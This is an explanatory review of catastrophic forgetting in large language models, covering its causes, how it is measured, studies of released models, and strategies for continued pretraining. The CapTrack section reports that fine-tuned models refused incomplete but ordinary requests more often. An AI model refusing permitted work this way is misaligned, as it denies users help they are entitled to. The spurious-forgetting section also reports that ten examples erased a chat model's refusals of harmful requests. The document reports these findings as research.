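# Managing catastrophic forgetting when updating large language models

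## Why training a language model on new data can erase what it knew

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of earlier abilities during further training. A large language model can lose factual knowledge, skills such as arithmetic, or safety behavior such as declining dangerous requests. This happens because the model stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numbers, its weights. Ordinary training on new data adjusts these weights only to improve performance on that data, so it can erase what the model learned earlier.

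A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, which takes most of the computing, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the result is a base model. Some developers then run continued pretraining, which is more next-token training on newer or more carefully chosen text. For example, OLMo-2 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, was trained on 4 trillion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a curated mix, about half of which came from the original web text (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*).

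Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from fixed example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and release one. They may later train that checkpoint again to add recent facts, a programming language or a specialty.

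Every training stage after the first starts from trained weights, so forgetting can begin well before release. A survey by Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), *Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models*, gives two examples. Companies that continue training a model on text from one sector, such as finance, risk reducing its general knowledge. Training for safety and politeness can also lower a model's general ability, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax.

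Retraining from scratch on old and new data together would avoid most of this forgetting. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, industry practitioners tend to retrain neural networks this way periodically, because training on the new data alone fails and continuing to train on a mixture of old and new data often gives disappointing results too. Cost is the obstacle for the largest language models. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, call the cost of pretraining prohibitive and describe fine-tuning an existing model as common practice. In OLMo-2, the second stage of training used one eightieth as many tokens as the first.

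The problem is older than language models. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) recounts their experiment. They trained a small network on 17 addition facts involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the "twos", and its accuracy on the ones fell to 20% within five rounds and to zero by the fifteenth.

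### What a training step does to the old loss

Training lowers a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability near 1 gives a loss near 0. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A plain training step subtracts h times the gradient from the weights, where h is a small number called the step size, or learning rate.

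Now take two losses, one on old data and one on new data, and a step that follows the new gradient only. For a small step,

change in old loss ≈ −h × (old gradient · new gradient)

where the dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose a model has just two weights, the old gradient is (1, 0), the new gradient is (−1, 1) and h is 0.1. The dot product is −1, so the old loss rises by 0.1. The new loss meanwhile falls by about 0.2, and a developer who watches only the new loss sees a good step. With a new gradient of (0, 1) the old loss would not have moved at all, to this approximation.

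Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, call a step that raises the old loss "interference" and one that lowers it "synergy". Checking the sign of the dot product between the old and new gradients takes little compute and can warn of interference. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used it to check each proposed step against gradients from a small store of old examples.

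The dot product is a sum over weights, so it can be split to show which weights cause forgetting. In the toy example, only the first weight does. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) splits the sum this way for large language models and classes roughly 50–75% of the weights as conflicting, while the other 25–50% reduce the old loss. Much of the effect on the old loss therefore cancels out within each update. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the cancelling would be nearly complete and forgetting mild, but the 1989 experiments contradicted this.

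There is a complication at the start of an update. If earlier training has brought the old loss close to a minimum, the old gradient is close to zero and the formula above predicts almost no change. What matters then is curvature, meaning how steeply the old loss bends upward as the weights move away. Write d for the total displacement of the weights and H for the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the old loss. Then, as *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) sets out,

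forgetting ≈ ½ dᵀHd

Suppose the old loss has curvature 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the old loss by ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05 nats, while moving the second by the same distance raises it by only 0.0005 nats. In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020) used this formula to derive an upper bound on forgetting, which is half the largest curvature times the squared distance the weights move. A flatter minimum or a smaller change in the weights therefore lowers this bound. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same two factors to language models, and suggests that curvature may explain why a model forgets safety training more readily when capability training follows it than it forgets capability training when the order is reversed.

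*PLATE* (2026) assumes that the curvature term dominates in a well-trained model, but direct measurements appear to conflict with this. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained small language models (135 million to 600 million weights) to classify sentiment and then to sort news by topic, and tracked the loss on the old task along individual updates. In their main sample, 19 updates raised that loss by more than 0.05 nats. The gradient term accounted for most of the rise in 17 of them, and curvature amplified the rise in the other two. The sample is small and every answer was a single token, so the exact split may not carry over to long-form text.

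The two accounts are compatible because the gradient formula gives the change in the old loss from one small step, and the curvature formula gives the total change over all the steps. The gradient of the old loss is near zero only at the starting point. Once the weights have moved by d, it is roughly Hd, so each later step also changes the old loss through the gradient. Over many small steps, these changes add up to roughly ½ dᵀHd.

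Neither formula includes the effect of the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice for large models, updates the weights using a running average of current and past gradients. Ruscio and colleagues separated the effects of the current gradient and the stored past gradients in 13 training runs. In all 13, the stored gradients pushed probability away from the old answers while the current gradient pushed it back, and most of the harm came from new-task gradients at least five updates old. Clearing the stored average partway through training gave a lower old-task loss after 32 further updates in all six Adam runs where they tried it. But when they compared branches of one model, Pythia-410M, at equal progress on the new task, the advantage nearly disappeared, so some of the benefit may come from learning the new task more slowly.

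Their experiments also suggest that a model can fail an old task without losing everything it learned about it. In three Pythia runs, accuracy on the old sentiment task fell to zero when the model could answer with any token. When the experimenters restricted the choice to the two old answers, accuracy was 63%, 78% and 81%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The model could often still tell positive from negative, but some other token had become more probable than either label. French describes a similar finding from early work on small networks, where a seemingly lost task sometimes came back after very little retraining. He adds that later work found forgetting that was harder to reverse.

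### Stability and plasticity

A model has to change its weights to learn, and those changes can also make it forget. French describes the design problem as building a system that is sensitive to new input without being radically disrupted by it. Measures that protect old abilities (stability) often make new ones harder to acquire (plasticity), a tradeoff researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma.

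A step that initially lowers the loss on old data will raise it if the step is long enough, because the gradient effect grows with the step size h and the curvature effect grows with h squared. Kalra and colleagues searched for the step size at which this happens in OLMo-2 7B by trying different values of h along the update direction and recomputing this loss. For updates computed mostly from mathematics text, the pretraining loss was about ten times as sensitive as the loss on other tasks.

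Researchers trained a language model on 1 billion tokens, varying the learning rate and the mix of old and new text. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, typically peaked with high learning rates and little old text. Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, held up best when the model's pretraining loss stayed low. The best compromise was about 60% old text at a learning rate of 0.00003.

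A model may not always have to lose old knowledge to learn something new. A network that forgets one of two tasks when trained on them in sequence can learn both if developers interleave them from the start, so van de Ven and colleagues conclude that limited capacity is not the cause of forgetting. Marek and colleagues agree for models with spare capacity, but not for models with little left. They pretrained models of 6 million weights on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty on changes to the model's earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

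Developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train a small one for a very long time, on up to 60,000 tokens per weight according to the same paper, so the saturated case probably arises in practice. Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting in these experiments, with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low, halving it roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same Spanish loss.

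### Scoring the damage

The standard measures come from a table of accuracies. Train a model on several tasks in sequence, test it on all of them after each stage, and write A(i,j) for its accuracy on task j after stage i. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato built such a table and defined two of the measures below from it, average accuracy and backward transfer. Suppose the scores, in percent, are these:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
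|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 80 | | |
| After stage 2 | 70 | 75 | |
| After stage 3 | 65 | 72 | 79 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, here 72. Average forgetting takes each task except the last, subtracts its final score from its best score so far, and averages the drops:

average forgetting = mean over earlier tasks of [best A(i,j) − final A(T,j)]

where T is the last stage. Task 1 has dropped by 15 points and task 2 by 3, so average forgetting is (15 + 3)/2 = 9 points. Backward transfer compares the final score with the score right after the model learned the task, A(T,j) − A(j,j), and here it is −9.

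The two measures agree in this table only because each task scored best right after its own stage. If task 1's scores had been 80, 84 and 65, its forgetting would be 19 points (84 − 65) and its backward transfer −15 (65 − 80). Backward transfer is positive when later training improves an old task. The forgetting measure in the survey by Zheng and colleagues includes the current score when finding the best one, so it is never negative and records such a gain as no change.

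In one test, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a single small network, without protection against forgetting, on 20 rotated versions of a handwritten-digit dataset in sequence. The more passes the network made over each task's data, the more accuracy it lost on earlier tasks. Backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after training on later ones, was −8 percentage points with one pass, −25 with two and −40 with five. Average accuracy across all tasks at the end of training was 53% with one pass and 43% with five.

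An average measure of forgetting can hide a large loss in a skill that a developer needs. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports average backward transfer, the change in scores on earlier tasks after later training, for Qwen3, an open language model. It was −18.5% for an unprotected baseline and −4.3% for a method that chooses training examples by their gradients. In the baseline, one stage of training on medical exam questions lowered the score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, by 32.5 points.

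The table also requires a list of tasks, which pretraining does not provide. For a released model, developers usually pick a set of benchmarks and treat the scores before the update as the first row. They can't detect changes in abilities they don't test. A benchmark total can also stay level while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so developers need to compare results question by question to find these changes.

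Accuracy also ignores changes that leave the top answer in place. KL divergence picks these up, because it compares whole probability distributions:

KL(p‖q) = sum over tokens of p × ln(p/q)

Let p be the old model's probabilities and q the updated model's. Suppose only two tokens can follow "The capital of France is". The old model gives "Paris" 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and the updated model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both models answer "Paris", so accuracy is unchanged. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), which is 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23 nats. It would be zero if the distributions were identical. Swapping p and q changes the result to about 0.31. Marek and colleagues, who define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, put the old model first, so the tokens to which it gave high probability carry the most weight.

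The main ways to reduce forgetting in language models are replaying old or self-generated text, penalizing changes to important weights, using low-rank adapters (LoRA), limiting updates to directions or layers that matter less to old abilities, training on the model's own outputs, and averaging or merging weights after training.

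## Measuring forgetting question by question in released models

Qwen2.5-Coder 7B is a coding model made by training Qwen2.5 7B, a general open model with seven billion weights, on a large body of code. The extra training made the model lose correct answers on about 9.5% of logic questions and gain them on about 9.7%, so its average logic score barely changed.

These counts come from Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, who compared almost 30 combinations of model and training method before and after an update. They object to averages because one piece of knowledge does not stand in for another. A model that learns the name of one US president has not made up for forgetting a different one. So they put the same questions to each model before and after the update and count changes in both directions:

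forgetting F = share of all questions that go from right to wrong

backward transfer BT = share of all questions that go from wrong to right

Backward transfer (BT) here counts only gains, so it is never negative, unlike the older measure of the same name, which subtracts losses from gains. Average accuracy changes by backward transfer minus forgetting (BT − F). Developers can calculate both for any two checkpoints, for example before and after training a model on newer text to move its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing.

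### Correcting for lucky guesses

Most knowledge benchmarks are multiple-choice, so some answers flip between right and wrong by luck. If a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options, every wrong answer is a failed guess. Guesses fail k − 1 times out of k on average, so there is one lucky answer for every k − 1 wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1).

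A lucky answer can turn into a wrong one after the update even though the model's knowledge is the same. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens by multiplying the lucky share before the update by the error rate after it:

F_chance = (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_post)

They subtract this from F and set any negative result to zero. The chance term for gains is identical, so the correction does not change the net change in accuracy unless a negative result is set to zero.

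Take a test with four options on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answer turns right. Raw forgetting is 10 points. The lucky share before the update is 0.20/3, or 6.7% of the questions, and multiplying by the later error rate of 0.30 gives 2 points. Corrected forgetting is therefore 8 points. (The paper prints "about 6%" for this drop, which its own formula does not give.)

The correction probably removes too little. It assumes that a lucky answer is no more likely than any other correct answer to become wrong later, but after an update a model will mostly guess again on the questions it guessed on before. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions and does not change. Under the guessing assumption, it answers 73.3% of the questions reliably and guesses on the other 26.7%. If it takes the test twice, luck alone flips 26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4, or 5%, of the questions from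 right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, so the remaining 3.7 would count as forgetting.

Real models are unlikely to guess this evenly, and a model that gets a question wrong will often repeat the same wrong answer, so the actual excess should be smaller. INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, gives a rough idea of how large the excess is. Harmon and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning left this model largely unchanged, yet it shows 1.3 points of forgetting and 1.4 points of backward transfer after the correction. Differences of a point or two between models therefore mean little.

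### What each kind of update cost

The questions came from 12 public benchmarks covering nearly 100 subjects. Each model had to reason step by step and finish with the letter of its answer. Base models also saw a few worked examples, because they do not reliably follow a format otherwise. The table gives selected totals as percentages of questions, after the chance correction.

| Update | Model | Lost | Gained |
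|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
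| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, 7B to 32B | 3.9–7.7 | 6.2–9.1 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Continued pretraining on one domain brought little improvement in other domains. The mathematics model lost the most in this group, including 20 of a possible 74 points on liberal arts subjects such as history and law. Harmon and colleagues report that larger models forget slightly less, but the code models show no clear trend, with losses of 6.8, 7.6, 8.0 and 6.4 points from smallest to largest.

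Instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, caused about as much forgetting as continued pretraining on code but brought larger gains. Qwen2.5 models gained 16 to 19 points in mathematics. Much of this gain probably came from making existing knowledge easier to use, since a base model often needs a carefully built prompt to use what it learned in pretraining.

The worst losses from instruction tuning were in a category called "culture", where Llama 3.1 8B lost 25 points out of a possible 79. The category consists of just two tasks from a reasoning benchmark, one on sports and one on movie recommendations, so the result is too narrow to support a claim about cultural knowledge in general. Harmon and colleagues also grouped their tests so that those in a category show similar trends, which tends to make the categories look more distinct than they otherwise would.

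Reasoning training teaches a model to write out a long chain of steps before it answers, through SFT on examples of such chains, reinforcement learning or both. When applied to a base model, it mostly produced large gains and losses similar to those of instruction tuning. The gains in mathematics were between 22 and 35 points for QwQ and the DeepSeek-R1 models. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B was the exception, as it lost 21.4 points and gained 6.7. In its individual answers, it often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

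When developers started from an instruction-tuned model, the amount and breadth of data mattered more. Training on small datasets changed little. With large ones, the results ranged from OpenThinker2 32B, which lost 2.9 points and gained 5.3, to OpenMath2 8B, which lost more than half of its earlier knowledge. OpenThinker's data covered a broad mix of subjects, while the heaviest losses followed training on mathematics or code alone. The models differ in too many other ways to prove that breadth was the cause, and Harmon and colleagues do not claim that any single factor explains the pattern. Mixing the old weights back in did not reliably help.

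Some of this loss comes from the format of the answers. The code-reasoning models sometimes failed to answer with a letter when the options were numbers, or put the answer inside Python code. The Qwen2.5-Coder models had similar problems when given a chat prompt without worked examples, and their apparent forgetting was much larger than with the examples. A flip from right to wrong therefore shows only that the model failed under one particular prompt and one method of extracting its answer.

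### Why earlier experiments found heavier losses

Most of these losses are milder than researchers had come to expect. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on a series of instruction tasks and found forgetting in nearly all of them. Harmon and colleagues, in their literature review, give the drop on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects, as about 10%. Luo and colleagues also found that larger models forgot more, among models with up to about seven billion weights.

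*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a harder sequence of eight datasets that included specialist questions, several languages, code and mathematics. After training on it, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat fell from 28.8% to 2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. According to *SAE-FD* (2026), a later paper that uses the same benchmark, each task has 5,000 training examples and the tasks follow a fixed order.

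The most likely reason for the gap is the training data. When a whole training stage covers only one task, nothing in it reinforces other behavior, whereas developers of general assistants usually train on many kinds of request together. The results for the released models fit this explanation, since the narrowly trained OpenMath2 and Nemotron models had losses similar in size to those in the older experiments.

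Scoring also accounts for some of the decline. Several TRACE tasks accept only an exact match with the reference answer, so a model that gives the right label inside a longer sentence scores zero. Jiang and colleagues, whose work Harmon and colleagues review, attribute most of the decline after TRACE training to a weaker ability to follow instructions.

A sample of released models also leaves out many failures, because developers normally test a model before they publish it and can discard a run that went badly. The low figures for instruction tuning are good evidence about the models people can download, but much weaker evidence about what will happen when a company fine-tunes one of those models on its own documents for the first time.

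### Losses outside factual knowledge

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, tested roughly that situation. They took seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, and trained them further on legal or medical data. The SFT set had 60,000 examples, half of them from the specialist field. They then used 28 existing benchmarks to measure what each model could do when prompted well, what it did by default, and how reliably it carried out instructions. They report changes as percentages of each model's earlier score, so their figures are not comparable with the point losses above.

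After legal training, the performance of one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model in other languages dropped by 16.4%. The model would still have passed an ordinary check, because its score rose by 0.4% on a test of factual knowledge and by 0.7% on a test of instruction-following.

SFT on legal data also changed models' default behavior. When a request lacked some information, Gemma models were 54.9% less likely to attempt an answer and Llama models 17.5% less likely, and both refused more often instead. Answers became more than a third shorter in both families but only 3.4% shorter in Qwen. Thede and colleagues accept that some changes of this kind should be judged by what the application needs. Shorter answers are not necessarily worse, but the extra refusals are harder to see as a harmless change of style.

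Models forgot far less under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In a comparison under matched conditions, the average decline was 2.7% with DPO and 12.7% with SFT. Running DPO after SFT also recovered some of the lost performance. In Llama models, for example, the loss in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%.

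Replacing the legal data with general instruction data brought no consistent improvement, which makes it harder to attribute forgetting to narrow training data alone. Broad data may protect only some abilities, or its benefit may depend on how closely the new answers resemble those the model already gives. Studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Luo found that larger models forgot more, Harmon found that they usually forgot slightly less, and CapTrack found no consistent relationship, so developers can't rely on a larger model to prevent forgetting.

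CapTrack has its own blind spot: it compares average scores, so gains and losses on individual questions can still cancel out.

### Whether the lost answers are gone

A wrong answer after an update can mean that the training erased the knowledge, or that the model still has it but no longer produces it in response to the same prompt. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their count does not distinguish between the two.

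Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that a model often retains its old knowledge after fine-tuning. On their account, a language model infers its task from the prompt, and fine-tuning biases that inference toward the new task, so the model handles other requests as if they were the new task too. A different prompt can then bring the old ability back, which would be impossible if training had erased it.

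Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested the idea with invented people so that they knew exactly which facts the model had seen. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 people, such as their birthdays, universities and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps.

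To find out what the model still knew about the original people, they took checkpoints saved during training on the new people. They retrained each one briefly on questions about half of the original people, then tested it on the other half. The retraining contained no answers for the people in the test, so any correct answers had to come from what the model still stored. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the checkpoint at the end of training.

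In a safety test from the same paper, ten training examples cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal of harmful requests from 100% to zero, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that anything had survived, because the ten refusals might simply have taught the model to refuse again, a problem the biographies don't have. Zheng and colleagues also ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct through the TRACE sequence. Accuracy on some tasks fell sharply, occasionally to zero, then rebounded during later training, so at least some of the damage on that benchmark was temporary.

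Longer training does destroy some knowledge. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, trained Llama-2 models on instruction data for ten epochs (ten passes over the same examples). After each stage, they retrained a copy for one epoch on ordinary web text to return it to the style of its pretraining. They chose passages that the original model already predicted well, so that the retraining wouldn't teach new facts. Copies from the early epochs recovered to the base model's scores or slightly above. Copies from the late epochs improved but stayed a few points below the base model on both MMLU and ARC, a set of science questions, which showed that some knowledge had been lost. Ten epochs is a lot of training, however.

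*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) suggests that new training hides and erases old knowledge at the same time, but at different speeds. The researchers pretrained a small model on two groups of invented people whose answers, such as hometowns, came from two lists with no overlap, one for each group. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly returned although those people never reappeared in training, and then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall only declined slowly.

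In their explanation, the new facts share sentence patterns and draw their answers from one part of the vocabulary, so training on them moves the model's internal representations of all the facts, old and new, in roughly the same direction, toward the new answers. This shift hides the old facts but leaves their positions relative to one another largely unchanged. The model's normalization layers rescale each representation to a fixed size, so a large common shift leaves little room for the details that distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has learned those details for the new facts, the shift starts to interfere, and training reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes that affect each old fact differently keep building up, and these cause the lasting loss.

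To test this explanation, they averaged the change in the model's output scores over old facts of the same type and subtracted that average. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, a real pretrained model. When the new facts paired invented people with random employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered, as before. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts never recovered. They think this is because a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it. Even then, most of the old facts were still in the weights. Removing the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of them, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.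 The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways too.

Users see the same wrong answer whether a fact is erased from the model or hidden, meaning still in the weights but not recalled. The difference matters to developers because a better prompt or a short round of retraining can recover a hidden fact, while the model has to learn an erased one again from data. Developers can distinguish the two by briefly retraining a copy of the updated model on text that contains none of the test answers, then repeating the question-by-question count. Any facts the model now recalls were still in the weights, and the rest may be gone, though a different prompt could still recover some of them.

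## Moving a knowledge cutoff forward with continued pretraining

A developer can move a model's knowledge cutoff forward by continuing the base model's pretraining on text published since the old cutoff. Two studies of this method seem to contradict each other. In one, models trained on 11 years of web crawls in date order performed worse on the older crawls unless the training also included old text. In the other, six released models trained on web text from 2024 and 2025 showed almost no net loss, even though the researchers added no old text.

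### Restarting a finished run

Pretraining normally ends at a very low learning rate. The usual schedule raises the rate to a peak early in the run (the warm-up) and then lowers it along half a cosine wave, often to a tenth of the peak:

rate = min + ½ × (max − min) × (1 + cos πs)

where s goes from 0 at the peak to 1 at the end of the run. With a peak of 0.0003 and a minimum of 0.00003, the rate is 0.000165 halfway down. A developer who continues at the final rate changes the weights so little per step that the model learns new text slowly. The alternative is to re-warm the model, which means raising the rate again and then repeating the decay.

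*Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Gupta, Thérien et al., 2023) tested re-warming the learning rate on Pythia 410M, an open model with 410 million weights. The model had already been trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English text collection from 2020. Its training then continued, without replay, on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources. A higher peak learning rate gave a lower final loss on SlimPajama but a higher one on the Pile. The length of the warm-up hardly mattered, though skipping it caused a brief spike in the loss. All the re-warmed models reached a lower loss on SlimPajama than a model trained on it from scratch.

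The higher learning rate itself caused some of the increase in loss on the old data. Gupta and colleagues re-warmed the same model while training it on more of the Pile, so the kind of text did not change. The loss on the Pile still rose, and it did not return to its starting level within the test's 50 billion tokens. They suggest that the model leaves a minimum during the warm-up and moves back toward it as the rate falls. This fits the curvature effect, which grows with the square of the step size. Long steps push a model up the sides of a narrow valley where it had settled with short steps.

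Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, added replay to this recipe. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed, so each replayed token replaced a new one. When moving from the Pile to SlimPajama, they used 5% replay, or about 15 billion old tokens and 285 billion new ones. When moving from the Pile to 200 billion tokens of German web text, a much larger change, they used 25%. With re-warming and replay, a 405-million-parameter model roughly matched one trained from scratch on both datasets in final loss and average benchmark score. A 10-billion-parameter model did too, but they tested it only on the move to SlimPajama.

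If the original model already exists, the SlimPajama update takes about half as much compute as retraining on all 600 billion tokens. SlimPajama overlaps with the original training data, so even a run without replay probably repeated some old text.

Ibrahim and colleagues also propose avoiding re-warming by holding the learning rate at a constant, fairly high level and lowering it only on a copy of the model intended for release. The next update starts from the version whose learning rate was never lowered.

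### A new web crawl every month

These experiments involved only a few updates, but a developer who wants to keep a model current must keep updating it for years. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *TiC-LM*, a project led from Apple, using 114 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first release, then updated them on each later release in turn. They tested roughly one checkpoint a year on text they had excluded from training, drawn from the whole period.

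In the smaller version of the experiment, each model saw 220 billion tokens in total. The 110 billion that remained after the first month, divided by 113 updates, gave about 0.97 billion tokens per update. Write B for this monthly budget, t for the number of months seen so far and α for the share that goes to the newest month. Li and colleagues divided the rest evenly:

tokens from each earlier month = (1 − α) × B / (t − 1)

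With α at one half, every update contains about 487 million new tokens. In the eleventh month, the other 487 million come from ten earlier months, at 49 million each. In the last month, the 487 million come from 113 earlier months, at 4.3 million each.

Li and colleagues also tried setting α to 1/t, so that every month seen so far, including the newest, contributes the same number of tokens. Each month supplies 88 million tokens to the eleventh update and 8.5 million to the last. In the last update, the newest crawl makes up less than 1% of the tokens, and the model sees 1/57 as much new text as it would with half replay.

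The table gives results for the 3-billion-weight model in the larger version of the experiment, which used 440 billion tokens in total. Each figure is the model's loss minus that of a reference model trained from scratch on all 114 months, in nats per token, so lower is better. A difference of 0.082 nats corresponds to a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 8.5% higher. Some figures are negative because the updated models saw twice as many tokens as the reference model.

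| Method | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| New text only, with a lower peak rate at each update | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| LwF penalty | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| EWC penalty | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half replay, with a lower peak rate at each update | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Equal-share replay | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

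Replay removed nearly all of the excess loss on older months. Equal shares preserved performance on old text slightly better than half replay but reduced performance on the current month much more. Without replay, models with 1 billion weights forgot somewhat more than those with 3 billion, but replay helped at both sizes.

Neither penalty worked nearly as well as replay. LwF (learning without forgetting) penalizes the KL divergence between the outputs of the previous month's checkpoint and those of the current model. A weak LwF penalty had little effect, and a strong one made every result worse. EWC (elastic weight consolidation), which discourages changes to the weights that matter most for older text, cut the excess loss on older months by about a third. But lowering the peak learning rate at each update achieved almost the same reduction and hurt performance on the current month less.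 It also required no extra computation, while the penalties increased the computation for the updates by about 30%.

Frequent updates also worked better with a lower peak learning rate. The best fixed peak was 0.0001, one-thirtieth of the peak in the initial training. In the 220-billion-token version, raising the peak to 0.001 increased the excess loss on older months from 0.072 to 0.197 and also worsened results on the current month. Gupta, Ibrahim and their colleagues had recommended returning to roughly the original peak. According to Li and colleagues, *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Parmar et al., 2024) started from the lowest rate of the original run. Li and colleagues think the recommendations differ because their own updates were much smaller and more frequent. If each re-warming does some damage, as the test on the Pile suggests, the total damage from a hundred of them at a high rate would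 be large.

A short trial would not have revealed the problem. Li and colleagues chose their settings using only the first ten months, since a real developer can't tune on future data. Over those months, training with a peak learning rate of 0.0001 and no replay left an excess loss of only 0.002 on earlier text.

### What the compute saving depends on

Li and colleagues report that updating a model with half replayed data and falling peak learning rates matched periodic retraining, which used 2.6 times as much computing. Retraining required seven models over the 11 years, trained on a total of 1.16 trillion tokens, compared with 440 billion for the updated model.

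How much updating saves depends on how often the developer wants a new model. Even the last retrained model was trained on only 220 billion tokens, so a developer who needed a single model in July 2024 could have trained it from scratch with half the tokens of the 440-billion-token update series. At equal token counts, retraining also preserved performance on older text better. The 220-billion-token run with half replay had an excess loss of 0.024 on older months, compared with −0.003 for the retrained models. Updating is the better choice when a developer would otherwise retrain from scratch every couple of years, because each new version reuses the training behind the previous one.

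Across 22 general benchmark tasks, the 440-billion-token model averaged 49.6 without replay and 50.1 with half replay, compared with 50.6 for a model trained from scratch on all the months. The updated models may still have been biased toward the web of May 2013, which supplied all of their initial training data.

### Where old text gets in the way

Replay helps on some subjects and hurts on others. Li and colleagues tested the 440-billion-token models on documentation for two programming libraries, NumPy (which dates from 1995) and PyTorch (released in 2016). For NumPy, half replay cut the excess loss on older versions from 0.054 to 0.029. For PyTorch, it raised the excess loss from −0.020 to 0.020, and equal-share replay raised it to 0.106. Crawls from before 2016 contain nothing about PyTorch, so replaying them takes up training that could have gone to relevant pages.

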